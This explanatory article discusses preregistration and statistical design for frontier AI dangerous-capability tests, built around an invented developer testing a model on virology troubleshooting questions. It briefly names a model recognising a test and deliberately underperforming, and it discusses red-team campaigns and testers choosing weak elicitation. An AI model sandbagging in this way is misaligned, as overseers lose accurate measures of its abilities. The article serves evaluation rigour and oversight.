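The table below shows what Halden might have written before testing H-4. It follows phases 1 to 3 of PREP-Eval and adds METR's link between results and actions. All the details are invented.

| Entry | Task | Halden's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1.1 | H-4 lacks expert-level skill at troubleshooting virology experiments. |
| Threat | 1.1 | A beginner uses H-4 to get past failed experiments while trying to make a dangerous virus. |
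| Model version | 1.2 | H-4, release candidate 3, with external filters off and trained refusals on. If Halden retrains the model, it repeats the test. |
| Elicitation budget | 1.3 | Two engineers for two weeks, up to 30 prompts, and $20 of computing per scored question. |
| Items | 2.2 | 200 LabFix questions, one run. Another 50 are for tuning prompts only. |
| Threshold | 2.3 | 60%, the novices' score. The main result is right answers divided by 200, with a 95% interval. |
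| Exclusions | 2.3 | Refusals count as wrong, and the report also gives the score without them. After more than 20 refusals, Halden cannot clear H-4 until it has tested a helpful-only version. A question drops out only if two virologists who have not seen H-4's answers find a mistake in it. |
| Action if the whole interval is below 60% | 3.1 | Accept the claim and release H-4 with the usual safeguards. |
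| Action if the interval includes 60% | 3.1 | Hold the release and run an uplift study. |
| Action if the whole interval is above 60% | 3.1 | Hold the release, run the uplift study, and add biology safeguards for an outside team to test. |
| Filing | 3.2 | Lodge the plan with a third party before the first scored question. |

This plan would have left Halden with much less to argue about afterwards. H-4 got 112 of 200 questions right, or 56%, with an interval of about 49% to 63%. Leaving out the 24 refusals raises the score to 64% and the interval to about 57% to 71%. Both intervals include 60%, so Halden must hold the release and run the uplift study however it treats refusals. The 24 refusals also exceed the limit of 20, so Halden needs a helpful-only version as well.

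The $20 figure applies METR's rule on computing. If a virologist earns $60 an hour and needs ten minutes for each question, the human cost is $10 per question, and twice that is $20. The whole run would cost up to $4,000, so the engineers' time is likely to be the larger expense.

Some entries need to be more exact than a short table allows. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The results across 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt and other settings ranged from strong anchoring to strong movement in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have picked almost any conclusion. Vaccaro therefore wants plans to give the precise model identifier, the full text of every prompt and the version of any model that grades the answers. She also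 wants researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand. Halden's limit of 30 prompts would mean little if its engineers had already tried 200 in the previous month.

Vaccaro allows plans with several stages if the rules for moving between them are fixed in advance. Halden's limit of 20 refusals is one such rule. The design of the uplift study should also be fixed in advance, in the same file as the rest of the plan. If Halden designs the study only after H-4 fails to clear LabFix, it can choose a design that H-4 is likely to pass, which is the danger METR described.

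A developer that does not yet know which version of a model it will test can write down a rule for choosing one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered an analysis in March 2026 for models that did not yet exist. The rule covered mid-tier conversational models from four named companies and excluded small and special-purpose versions. The first model to qualify was Grok 4.20. Halden could similarly commit to testing the first version of H-4 that its engineers propose for release.

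Even a longer version of this table could leave out something important. Reuel and colleagues include "contamination, gaming & awareness" among the matters to deal with before a run. Halden's plan doesn't check whether LabFix questions leaked into H-4's training data or whether H-4 might recognise the test and underperform. A plan can also be complete without being cautious. Halden could have filled in every entry but set its threshold at 75%. H-4's whole interval would then have been below the threshold under either treatment of refusals, and only the limit of 20 refusals would have held up the release. So the justifications that Carro and colleagues ask for matter as much as the entries. Outsiders can challenge the argument for setting the threshold at the novices' score, and a 75% threshold would also need an argument they could challenge.

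### Small teams and large laboratories

Carro and colleagues think PREP-Eval will be most valuable to small and medium-sized teams that lack an established way of testing. They did not write it mainly for companies like Halden, and they consider it unlikely to cover the whole process that a big laboratory has to carry out for a frontier model. They recommend it where results will serve as evidence in audits, outside reviews or high-stakes decisions. They advise against using it for very short projects, purely exploratory work and routine tests whose methods and decision criteria are already settled.

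A biology test before a frontier release may be hurried and routine even though a high-stakes decision depends on it. A large developer could partly address this by writing one protocol for each test it repeats and changing only the entries that differ between models, such as the version and the elicitation budget. Coordinating dozens of tests that share staff, computing and a release date is harder, and PREP-Eval offers less help with that.

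There is not yet much evidence of how the protocol performs in use, either. In the five real cases, Carro and colleagues applied it to studies other people had already designed, and the face-recognition case is fictitious. None of the six shows a team that followed the protocol from the start, so they cannot show how much time it takes or how often it changes a design. Carro and colleagues also say the protocol is less suitable for uplift studies, which may need a different one based on methods from psychology and the social sciences. For the study Halden now has to run, RAND's suggestions and the guidelines by Kelly and colleagues would be better starting points.

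## Where would a protocol be registered, and who could read it?

Halden's plan for testing H-4 ends with an instruction to register it with a third party before the first scored question. The third party could be a public website, a government institute or a service that stores successive versions of files. This choice greatly affects what people outside Halden can later check.

### From time stamp to final report

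PREP-Eval, by Carro and colleagues, has testers register their plan before collecting data and their final report at the end, so a reader can compare the two. If Halden's plan counted refusals as wrong answers and its report gave only the 64% score that excludes them, the reader would notice the change.

Someone other than Halden has to time-stamp the plan so that Halden cannot alter the date. The report also has to state when testing began, because a plan stamped 3 March proves little if H-4 might have answered its first question on 2 March. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models. Only 18.4% of the papers they had in full stated when the evaluation took place.

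Carro and colleagues allow the text to be public or sealed, and suggest secure third parties or review boards as readers when the public should not see it. A developer can commit publicly to a sealed plan by publishing its hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single comma changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the text. Halden could post the hash in March and the plan in June, and anyone could then recompute the hash to confirm that the plan had not changed.

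Plans also change for good reasons. For example, two virologists might find that a LabFix question has two correct answers. An amendment should get its own time stamp, and the original should stay in place, so that readers can see whether the change came before or after the first results.

### Three places to keep a plan

Psychologists mostly use public repositories. The Open Science Framework (OSF) hosts more than 100,000 public registrations, according to Vaccaro, and AsPredicted offers a shorter form, which starts by asking whether the researchers have already collected data. Both platforms timestamp registrations. Researchers can keep the text hidden for a time, so Halden could register five hidden plans with different thresholds and later reveal only the one that H-4 passed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* points out that AsPredicted flags and blocks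 near-duplicates, and that the OSF makes registrations public once an embargo ends. On the OSF, Halden's four unused plans would eventually become public.

Gringras and Salahshoor registered their own audit on the OSF. They report statistically significant results for two of their three confirmatory hypotheses. Because the third is in the registration, they could not have quietly dropped it. But the papers they audited were already public, so the time stamp cannot show that nobody had looked at the data before the audit was registered.

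A private deposit suits plans that are too hazardous to publish. A government institute could hold Halden's description of the threat and even the LabFix questions, and its staff could compare them with the final report. The public would have to rely on what the institute chose to disclose, much as with the attestations that McCaslin and colleagues suggest for withheld details. A useful statement would give the date of the deposit, whether the report matched the plan, and how many plans Halden had lodged for the same model. Without that last number, Halden could still use the loophole of lodging five sealed plans.

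The third option is a versioned repository, such as one on GitHub, which keeps every saved version of a file. Carro and colleagues suggest it for teams that revise their plans often. Zhang (2026) used one in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, which tested whether models could work out unfamiliar laws of physics, such as a world where force is proportional to speed. Before any official run, Zhang put the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and grading scripts for each world into a single file, wrote the file's hash into its header and tagged that version. An automatic check recomputes the hash whenever someone saves a change, and rejects the change if the result doesn't match the hash in the header. To correct a flawed criterion, Zhang creates a new version with its own hash and tag, and the old version remains the reference for experiments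 already run under it.

Zhang calls this pre-registration "irreversible", which is a little strong. The check catches an unannounced edit to the file, but whoever controls such a repository can usually rewrite its history, replace the file and the hash together, and set the dates by hand. Outsiders can be sure of the dates only if somebody else kept a copy at the time. Depositing the tagged version on the OSF would solve this with almost no extra work.

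| Where the plan is | Who can read it | What an outsider can verify | What an outsider cannot verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public repository | Everyone, at once or after an embargo | The date, the original text and any departures from it | Whether the testers ran the test before registering |
| Private deposit with an institute | The institute's staff | Only that the institute vouches for the date and the match | The text, and whether the testers ran the test before registering |
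| Versioned repository | Everyone, or people the owner invites | Each amendment and the order of the amendments | The dates, unless someone else has a copy, and whether the testers ran the test before registering |

### What the UK institute calls preregistration

The UK government's AI Security Institute designs its experiments and drafts the report before it starts setting up the model it will test, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Research directors and outside advisers have time to comment. The institute says this "amounts to 'preregistration'".

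The document covers the risk models, tasks, human or AI baselines, scoring and analysis, along with the headline statements the testers expect to make. Drafting these statements in advance helps because a tester who writes "the model shows no significant increase in capability" must think about which scores would justify it. The document sets guidelines for elicitation but leaves out the final prompts and settings, which the testers work out once they have the model. This omission does less harm because they tune on separate tasks from the ones they score.

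The institute's reasons are mostly practical. Developers may be about to release the model, and the institute allows only one to two weeks for its lightest tier of testing, including quality checks and the report. Preparing beforehand leaves less work to rush. The institute does not mention having anyone else time-stamp its plan or later comparing the plan with the report, and the post does not link to a public protocol. Outsiders therefore have to trust the institute's account of what it planned. If institutes held developers' plans, they would also need somewhere to lodge their own, perhaps with a sister institute abroad.

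### Registering for the next model

Pre-registration works in psychology because the data do not exist when researchers file the plan. But anyone with access to a language model can run a study on it in minutes and keep trying different analyses until a result looks statistically significant, which is called p-hacking. To ensure that the plan comes before the data, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (June 2026) proposes that researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for choosing a future model, and run the confirmatory analysis on the first model that fits the rule.

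The researchers tried this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model labeled 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so the researchers assumed that none were AI-written. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day was lower in calories. Nobody had tried to change what these people ate, so the second day should have been lower about half the time.

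They then played the part of a researcher who wants to find an effect. They tried 11 configurations that varied features such as leading instructions, worked examples, randomness settings and whether the model received items singly or in batches of ten. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13 of the 100 reviews as AI-written when it received them in batches, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled none.

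The researchers started with 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026 they registered the whole procedure on AsPredicted, including the 11 configurations, the thresholds and the rule for choosing later models. Grok 4.20 was the first to qualify and became the confirmatory case. Only one of the seven hacks that had worked on the preceding model, GPT-5.4, also worked on Grok 4.20. Five more models served as exploratory follow-up: Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

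Across all 20 models, 17 of 23 hacks on the review task (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 on the diet task (73%). The failure rate was still at least 60% when the imagined cheat registered the most promising configuration. It was at least 50% within each company's models, though some of those groups were very small. The method also did not seem to hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected this about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. Someone who registered on a random day during the study would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model.

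Waiting for a newer model, without registering anything, would not have given the same protection. Four of the six later models still produced a false effect under at least one configuration. On Grok 4.20, 5 of the 22 combinations of task and configuration produced one, and a researcher free to search could have reported any of the five.

The diet result is weaker than it looks because the threshold of 53 out of 100 is low. A model that guessed at random would reach it about 31% of the time, so a hack that worked only by chance would fail on the next model about 69% of the time, compared with the measured rate of 73%. The researchers set the threshold low so they could detect small shifts with just 100 items, but only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, the level they say a standard test would require for significance. The experiment is good evidence that configurations that succeed by chance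 seldom succeed again on the next model, but it is less informative about a prompt that shifts every model's answers in the same direction.

The claim that the later models did not exist at registration also conflicts with *Release Notes* (2026) from SpaceXSI, the company that makes Grok. The notes list Grok 4.20 as live on 10 March, 15 days before the researchers registered. The researchers used the date on OpenRouter's page *Grok 4.20*, which is 31 March. OpenRouter is a service that gives access to many companies' models. Somebody could therefore have tried the configurations on Grok 4.20 before 25 March, although there is no sign that the researchers did. Their conclusion still holds under a stricter reading of the rule that excludes Grok 4.20, because the next eligible model was Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, and none of the seven hacks worked on it. A plan like this should probably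 define a model's release as the first day that anyone outside the company could use it, on any service.

### Running the test first and registering it afterwards

A future model is hard to test early unless you work for the company training it. Halden has H-4 for weeks before the public does, so its testers could run LabFix one evening, see a score of 56%, write a plan under which 56% is a pass, and register it the next morning with an accurate time stamp. The full run would cost $4,000 at most. Carro and colleagues call this covert "post-registration", and none of the three kinds of repository would detect it.

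Vaccaro argues that AI experiments need registration because they are so cheap. The expense of recruiting people used to discourage researchers from trying every variation, and with AI something else has to discourage them. She disagrees with Horton and colleagues, economists who doubted in 2023 that registration would bring any benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She adds that reviews of existing studies also cost almost nothing to redo, yet medical researchers came to endorse PROSPERO, a registry for such reviews. Her template makes researchers attest that they have not begun to collect data. She accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but a false attestation at least leaves a record that could later embarrass them.

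Carro and colleagues hope that public comments will deter post-registration. If a reviewer made Halden replace 40 of its questions, the score it had already obtained in secret would no longer match the plan. That would be a serious deterrent in a drug trial, where the company would have to recruit new patients, but Halden could secretly rerun the revised test the same night.

Access logs might do more, because a record of when each version of H-4 answered which questions would show whether Halden had run LabFix too early. Vaccaro encourages researchers to archive complete logs of inputs and outputs, mainly because companies can change a model without changing its name. But Halden could edit its own logs or run the test on a machine that keeps none, so someone else would have to hold the logs and know about all the machines. Outside evaluators may also not want full logs to exist. The AI Security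 Institute mentions protecting its tests with guarantees that a developer will *not* log them. A log of times and model versions that omits the questions might be an acceptable compromise.

Having a third party hold the questions looks more promising to me than having it hold the logs, because Halden cannot run questions it does not have.

If an outside group wrote the 200 scored questions and released them only after Halden had filed its plan, early access to H-4 would be of limited use to Halden. It could still write similar questions and estimate the score, but with a result of 56% and a threshold of 60%, a rough estimate would be a poor guide to which plan H-4 would pass. The outside group would have to run the test itself or write new questions for the next model, because Halden would have seen the old ones.

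Halden could also register before it finishes training H-4. This is the closest a developer can get to the next-model method, but it isn't equivalent because developers can test unfinished versions during training. Prompts that suit an unfinished model may not suit the final one, so Halden could register the threshold and the treatment of refusals early and add the prompts later, before the scored run. For a new test, Reuel and colleagues look for even earlier registration. Under their reporting system, a test's makers report whether they publicly registered its design, including how they would select or exclude tasks, before they built it. Halden would have to answer no, because it wrote all 250 LabFix questions before it planned anything else.

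### No registry for frontier tests yet

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public registry for the protocols of frontier evaluations. The closest thing is Inspect Evals, a collection of tests built around the UK institute's open-source testing software. According to its *About the Register*, it stopped accepting new code in May 2026 and now takes short entries that point to code kept elsewhere. An entry describes how to run a test, but not what a developer planned to conclude from it. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposed national databases to which developers would report frontier models before deploying them. Entries would cover models rather than test plans, but could easily include a plan's date and hash.

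Several researchers have proposed registries or pre-registration requirements for AI research. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* suggests a public registry of all pre-registered analyses that use language models. Carro and colleagues write that a repository of pre-registrations and evaluations "will be needed", but leave open who should run it. In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) propose that conferences and journals require pre-registration for AI research, and say that none did at the time. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, but these drew few submissions compared with the main event. Such a requirement would not cover a developer that publishes its results only in its own model report.

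Halden could put a plan, or the hash of one, on the OSF today without waiting for any of this. A shared registry would mainly make missing results easier to notice. ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000 and has more than half a million entries, lets anyone look up a trial and see whether results ever followed. If a developer registered ten tests of a model and reported eight, a similar list would show the other two, even if the plans stayed sealed.

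## How are planned tests separated from exploratory ones?

Testers usually separate planned tests from exploratory ones by searching freely on some data, applying a fixed plan to other data, and labeling which results came from which. A confirmatory test has to be fixed before the testers see the data, but much of AI testing is a search, so testers often don't know in advance what they will do and can't easily register a plan. During elicitation, they try prompts, tools and settings until the model does as well as they can make it do, and a red team changes its attacks according to what has just worked.

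### Why the label matters

*Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes exploratory research as open-ended work that produces hypotheses and confirmatory research as work that tests hypotheses the researchers already hold. It calls for more of both. Researchers who notice a pattern in a dataset cannot properly test for it in the same data, because the pattern is bound to be there. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that presenting an exploratory finding as confirmatory, even by accident, makes people overconfident in a result that is more likely to be false.

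Herrmann and colleagues think most machine-learning experiments have this problem. Researchers usually compare methods to promote a new one of their own, and they choose the datasets and the measure of success. In one study of methods for predicting survival times, almost any method, even a simple baseline, could rank almost anywhere depending on these choices.

They also caution that confirmatory and exploratory research lie on a continuum. Researchers seldom know what wider population their datasets represent, so even a carefully planned comparison is only roughly confirmatory. The same is true of LabFix, and "confirmatory" means only that the testers could not pick the result.

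### Eleven prompts and one threshold

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and sets its rule-out threshold at 55%. Its testers write eleven prompt configurations, the same number as in the next-model experiment, and score each on a different set of 100 questions. The testers don't know that the model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, whichever configuration they use.

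The scores will still differ by chance. Each has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. On average, the highest of eleven independent draws from a normal distribution is about 1.59 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is equally far below it. The best score will therefore average about 58% (50 + 1.59 × 5), and the worst about 42%.

| What the testers report | Average score | Chance that it falls below 55% |
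|---|---|---|
| One configuration, chosen beforehand | 50% | 82% |
| The highest of the eleven | 58% | 11% |
| The lowest of the eleven | 42% | Almost 100% |
| The mean of all eleven | 50% | Over 99% |

The model is the same in every row, and each score accurately records what it did. Testers who can choose which scores to report after seeing them can nearly always find a passing score, and usually a failing one too.

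In practice, testers tend to run all their prompts on the same questions. A hard question is hard under any wording, so the scores rise and fall together and the gap is smaller. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by tuning prompts for eleven openly available models on mathematics and law questions. The highest score on each shortlist of prompts averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method.

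Those figures probably overstate the role of luck. The reference value is a weighted average over the shortlist, in which a prompt scoring 40% counts only about 1.2 times as much as one scoring 20%. Some of the gap therefore exists because the best prompt really was better than the others, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between reporting rules contribute. Their split-half test is a better guide. They repeatedly chose the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, and the average fell by only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

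Even a gap that small can change which prompt scores higher. When chosen and scored on the same questions, the best prompt for one Mistral model scored 17.6% in mathematics, compared with 16.9% for the default prompt. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another gave an average of 16.7%, slightly below the default.

### Search on one set, score on another

The testers with eleven configurations can solve their problem the same way, by picking the highest-scoring configuration and running it once on 100 new questions. The luck that raised its first score does not affect the second, so the new score averages 50%.

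The held-out set removes the bias but preserves real improvements from elicitation. If one of the eleven configurations lets the model answer 65% of questions correctly, it will score highest about nine times in ten, and its score on the held-out questions will average 65%.

In ordinary machine learning, held-out data guard against a model that has memorised its training examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that prompt testing also needs held-out data, because researchers choose their prompt to suit the questions they have seen, even though trying a new prompt does not change the model.

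The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using three sets of test items with no overlap. Testers use two to five items to explore the model's behavior by hand, a larger set for tuning, and an evaluation set that they do not look at until tuning is finished. They also record what they changed at each step, why, and how it affected the results.

Under its plan, Halden may try up to 30 prompts on 50 tuning questions. With so many prompts and so few questions, the tuning score of the winning prompt could easily be ten points too high by luck. This does no harm as long as Halden doesn't report that score as the result.

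The held-out set can serve as a planned test only once, though. If Halden dislikes its 56% score, tunes further and runs the same 200 questions again, those questions have become part of the tuning. Halden then needs new questions, or it has to label the second score exploratory.

### Searching too much and searching too little

Most advice about exploratory research comes from fields where researchers hope to find something. Carro and colleagues list ways a developer can make its model look more able, such as reporting only the benchmarks on which it does well or testing it on its training data. A developer advertising ability gains from trying too many configurations, because each one is another chance of a high score.

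A developer claiming that a danger is absent wants a low score, and the easiest way to get one is to test the model with little effort. Its testers could register a plan with one basic prompt, no tools and a small computing budget, and follow it exactly. The test would formally count as confirmatory but provide almost no evidence about the danger.

Holding back a set of questions does not help when testers miss the best configuration. If the testers with eleven configurations never think of the one that reaches 65%, their held-out score will average 50%, and they will have an 82% chance of clearing a model they should not clear. This error can be far larger than the point or so that Zhang and colleagues' models gained by luck. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to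 twentyfold increase in training compute. Gringras and Salahshoor write that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

A safety protocol therefore needs a minimum elicitation effort as well as a fixed analysis, but it is hard to say how high that minimum should be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for roughly the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. It adds that testers have no clear place to stop, since they can always improve a score somehow, and it leaves the right amount of effort as an open question. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of people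 who might misuse the model.

When a developer promises to base its testing effort on the resources of likely attackers, outsiders can check the promise only if the developer describes those attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for its commitments on this point. The developer had listed its techniques and linked its effort to the resources of likely attackers, but had not said what those resources were or how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

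METR (2024) wrote a stopping rule that testers could copy into a protocol. During practice, testers sort the model's failures by how easily someone could fix them. Spurious failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, are the easiest to fix. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, are the hardest. Trade-offs fall in between, because a fix for one task might cause trouble on others. Testers fix every spurious failure and work on the rest until they have dealt with all the major types, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing.

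The testers then run the test tasks, where they continue to fix spurious failures but not real ones. When a failure is spurious, they can fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. An outsider can read the records of failed runs to check whether the testers followed the procedure. Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team tries to find one.

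METR lets testers step in during the scored run, but limits the risk by requiring that their discretion about excluding or repeating runs not lower the total score. If testers are too generous, the developer may delay a release unnecessarily, which is usually a much less serious mistake than clearing a dangerous model.

Under this rule, which treats refusals as spurious, Halden would have to remove H-4's 24 refusals with a little fine-tuning and rerun those questions, or count them all as successes. The second option would raise the score from 112 to 136 out of 200, or from 56% to 68%, which is above the 60% threshold. That option is probably too harsh for a multiple-choice test, since H-4 would have got some of those questions wrong. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

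### A template with labels

The template in Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* is meant mainly to keep researchers from searching too much for a result. She designed it for experiments in which AI models replace human participants, for example in economic games. These experiments usually have no test set to hold back, so they depend more on labeling each test as planned or exploratory.

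Researchers declare beforehand which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory, and they report each under its label. For each confirmatory analysis, they name the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule. They also say whether they will drop refused or garbled answers, retry them, fill them in with an estimate or count them as a separate category. Exploratory analyses don't need these commitments, but researchers must keep them separate from the confirmatory claims.

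Researchers using the template report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped the final hypotheses. Vaccaro does not regard extensive testing during development as misconduct, since trying fifteen prompts, for example, can be part of good design. But readers should know how many prompts the researcher tried, because the researcher may have kept the one that produced the expected pattern.

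Researchers should report robustness checks just as openly. Vaccaro's anchoring demonstration covered nine models. A researcher could have picked three from different companies that all showed the effect and presented them as proof that it was general. Her template requires researchers to list every model and prompt variant in advance and report all the results. A plan can also include the whole range of configurations, with a rule for combining their results, such as taking the average or the worst case.

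One objection is that separating planned tests from exploratory ones would discourage chance discoveries. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still report unexpected findings if they label them as exploratory, and that such findings become more credible if a registered follow-up confirms them.

The template sets no minimum amount of prompt development for danger tests. Halden could truthfully write "one prompt version, no pilot runs", which would look admirably clean in a psychology experiment but should worry the reader of a biology test. The number of prompts tried is worth publishing because lucky scores on the tuning questions are more likely when many were tried, and elicitation may have been weak if there were only a few.

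### What an unexpected finding is worth

Red-teaming is harder to specify in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes red teams' ability to adapt to the system they are testing as a key advantage. A team that had to list all its attacks beforehand would lose that advantage. The report also notes that results vary with the team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

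Suppose one of Halden's virologists, working outside the plan, gets H-4 to solve a hazardous laboratory problem that LabFix does not cover. The finding is exploratory, but Halden should act on it at once, because a long search that could produce a high score by luck can't easily make a model write out a detailed, working solution beyond its abilities. The virologist may still have misjudged the answer, so a colleague should try to reproduce it while Halden holds the release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* expresses the strength of such evidence as 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false positive. If that chance is 5%, a reproduced success multiplies by 20 the odds that the model has the ability.

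A reassuring LabFix score would not remove the concern. If H-4 scored 45% on the planned test but still solved the virologist's problem, the most likely explanation is that LabFix misses something. A surprisingly high multiple-choice score is weaker evidence, because it could be the highest of many configurations by chance. It justifies a pause and a run on new questions.

Now suppose that the virologist tries for a week and gets nothing dangerous. This result alone cannot support a claim that H-4 is safe, because nobody set in advance how hard the virologist had to try, and nobody knows how often such an attempt would succeed against a dangerous model. Using many prompts does not solve this problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* counts a campaign of a hundred prompts as a single trial if each prompt depends on the last.

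A planned campaign can provide evidence of safety if its success rates are known. In one of the paper's illustrations, a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is acceptable are multiplied by (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If it would succeed against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, the factor is only 1.5. Testers can estimate the success rate against dangerous models by running the campaign on a reference model that they know has the ability. According to the paper, laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the rate. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate, and if a model recognises the test and holds back, a failed campaign is weaker evidence of safety than the formula indicates.

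Testers can also turn an exploratory finding into a planned test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that Anthropic has described red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative evaluations. Halden could write a new set of questions based on the virologist's discovery, fix the threshold and the minimum effort, and register the plan as a dated amendment. If it retrains H-4 in the meantime, the new set should include problems the virologist never tried, because H-4 may have learned to refuse only the one that caused concern.

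## How much testing is enough, and which analyses should be fixed in advance?

Halden's plan for LabFix did not specify how to handle crashed runs, which formula to use for the interval, or whether anyone could look at the results halfway through. A fuller statistical analysis plan might look like this.

| Entry | Halden's choice |
|---|---|
| Primary measure | Right answers divided by 200 |
| Unit of analysis | The laboratory procedure, since questions about the same procedure are related |
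| Items | 200 questions, five on each of 40 procedures |
| Runs per item | One |
| Refusals and crashes | A refusal counts as wrong. Testers rerun a crashed question until it finishes, and report how many crashed. |
| Comparison | A fixed threshold of 60% |
| Interval | 95% Wilson interval (explained below), widened for related questions |
| Multiple tests | LabFix is the only primary test |
| Stopping rule | Nobody sees a score until H-4 has finished all 200 questions |
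| Decision rule | Clear H-4 only if the whole interval is below 60% |

The plan should include everything that affects the decision. Breakdowns that don't affect it, such as scores for different kinds of virus, can stay exploratory. Halden also has to show that 200 questions are enough, which depends on how much a score can differ from its true value by chance.

### How many questions?

Most recent work on this starts from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. Its standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

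SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

for *n* independent right-or-wrong questions and a score of *p*. With 48 questions and a score near 50%, this is √(0.5 × 0.5/48) = 0.072. The 95% interval is then about 14 points either way, so the model's true score could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

Testers can rearrange the formula to find how many questions they need. Suppose a model's true score is 50% and they want to show that it is below a threshold of 60%. They accept a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is exactly at the threshold, and they want a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of clearing this model.

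1. A model at the threshold has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/*n*) = 0.490/√*n*. It will score more than 1.645 standard errors below 60% only 5% of the time, so the pass mark should be 0.60 − 0.806/√*n*.
2. A model at 50% has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. It will score less than 0.842 standard errors above 50% in 80% of tests, so the pass mark should also be 0.50 + 0.421/√*n*.
3. The two pass marks are equal when 0.10 = 1.227/√*n*. This gives *n* = 150.5, so the test needs 151 independent questions.

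Halden's rule is stricter because it requires the whole 95% interval to be below 60%. This leaves only a 2.5% chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold and raises the number of questions needed to 191. Halden's 200 questions were therefore a reasonable choice if it expected H-4 to score about 50%. If H-4's true score is 56%, the test needed 1,187 questions, and with 200 the model had only about a one-in-five chance of being cleared. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using power analysis to choose the number of items where possible. This would have shown Halden in advance that a model so close to the threshold would probably not be cleared with 200 questions.

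The threshold may be uncertain too. If Halden's 60% came from 20 novices whose scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, its standard error is 15/√20 = 3.4 points, almost the same as H-4's 3.5. The gap between H-4 and the novices would then be 4 points, plus or minus 9.5.

### Why extra runs cannot replace questions

Running each question several times is often easier than writing new ones, but it removes only part of the uncertainty. Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) in two:

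Variance of the mean score = (between-item variance + within-item variance/*K*)/*n*

*K* is the number of runs per question. The between-item variance reflects how much the model's chance of success differs across questions, and the within-item variance reflects how much its results on the same question differ across runs. Only the within-item part shrinks as *K* grows.

In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. For a single run, they add up to 1/4, the 0.5 × 0.5 in the calculation for 48 questions.

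| Questions | Runs of each | Answers to grade | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 48 | ±14.1 points |
| 48 | 4 | 192 | ±10.0 points |
| 48 | 10 | 480 | ±8.9 points |
| 48 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±8.2 points |
| 192 | 1 | 192 | ±7.1 points |

Asking 192 questions once is better than asking 48 questions any number of times. Testers also have to average each question's scores across runs before they calculate the standard error. If they treated the 480 answers in the third row as separate questions, they would report ±4.5 points, about half the correct figure.

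Extra runs can be even less useful for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran models about ten times on each task of an agent benchmark. On most tasks, the models always succeeded or always failed. Within-item variance is close to zero in such a test, so a test with 48 tasks and an average score near 50% would have an interval of about ±14 points however many times testers repeated the tasks.

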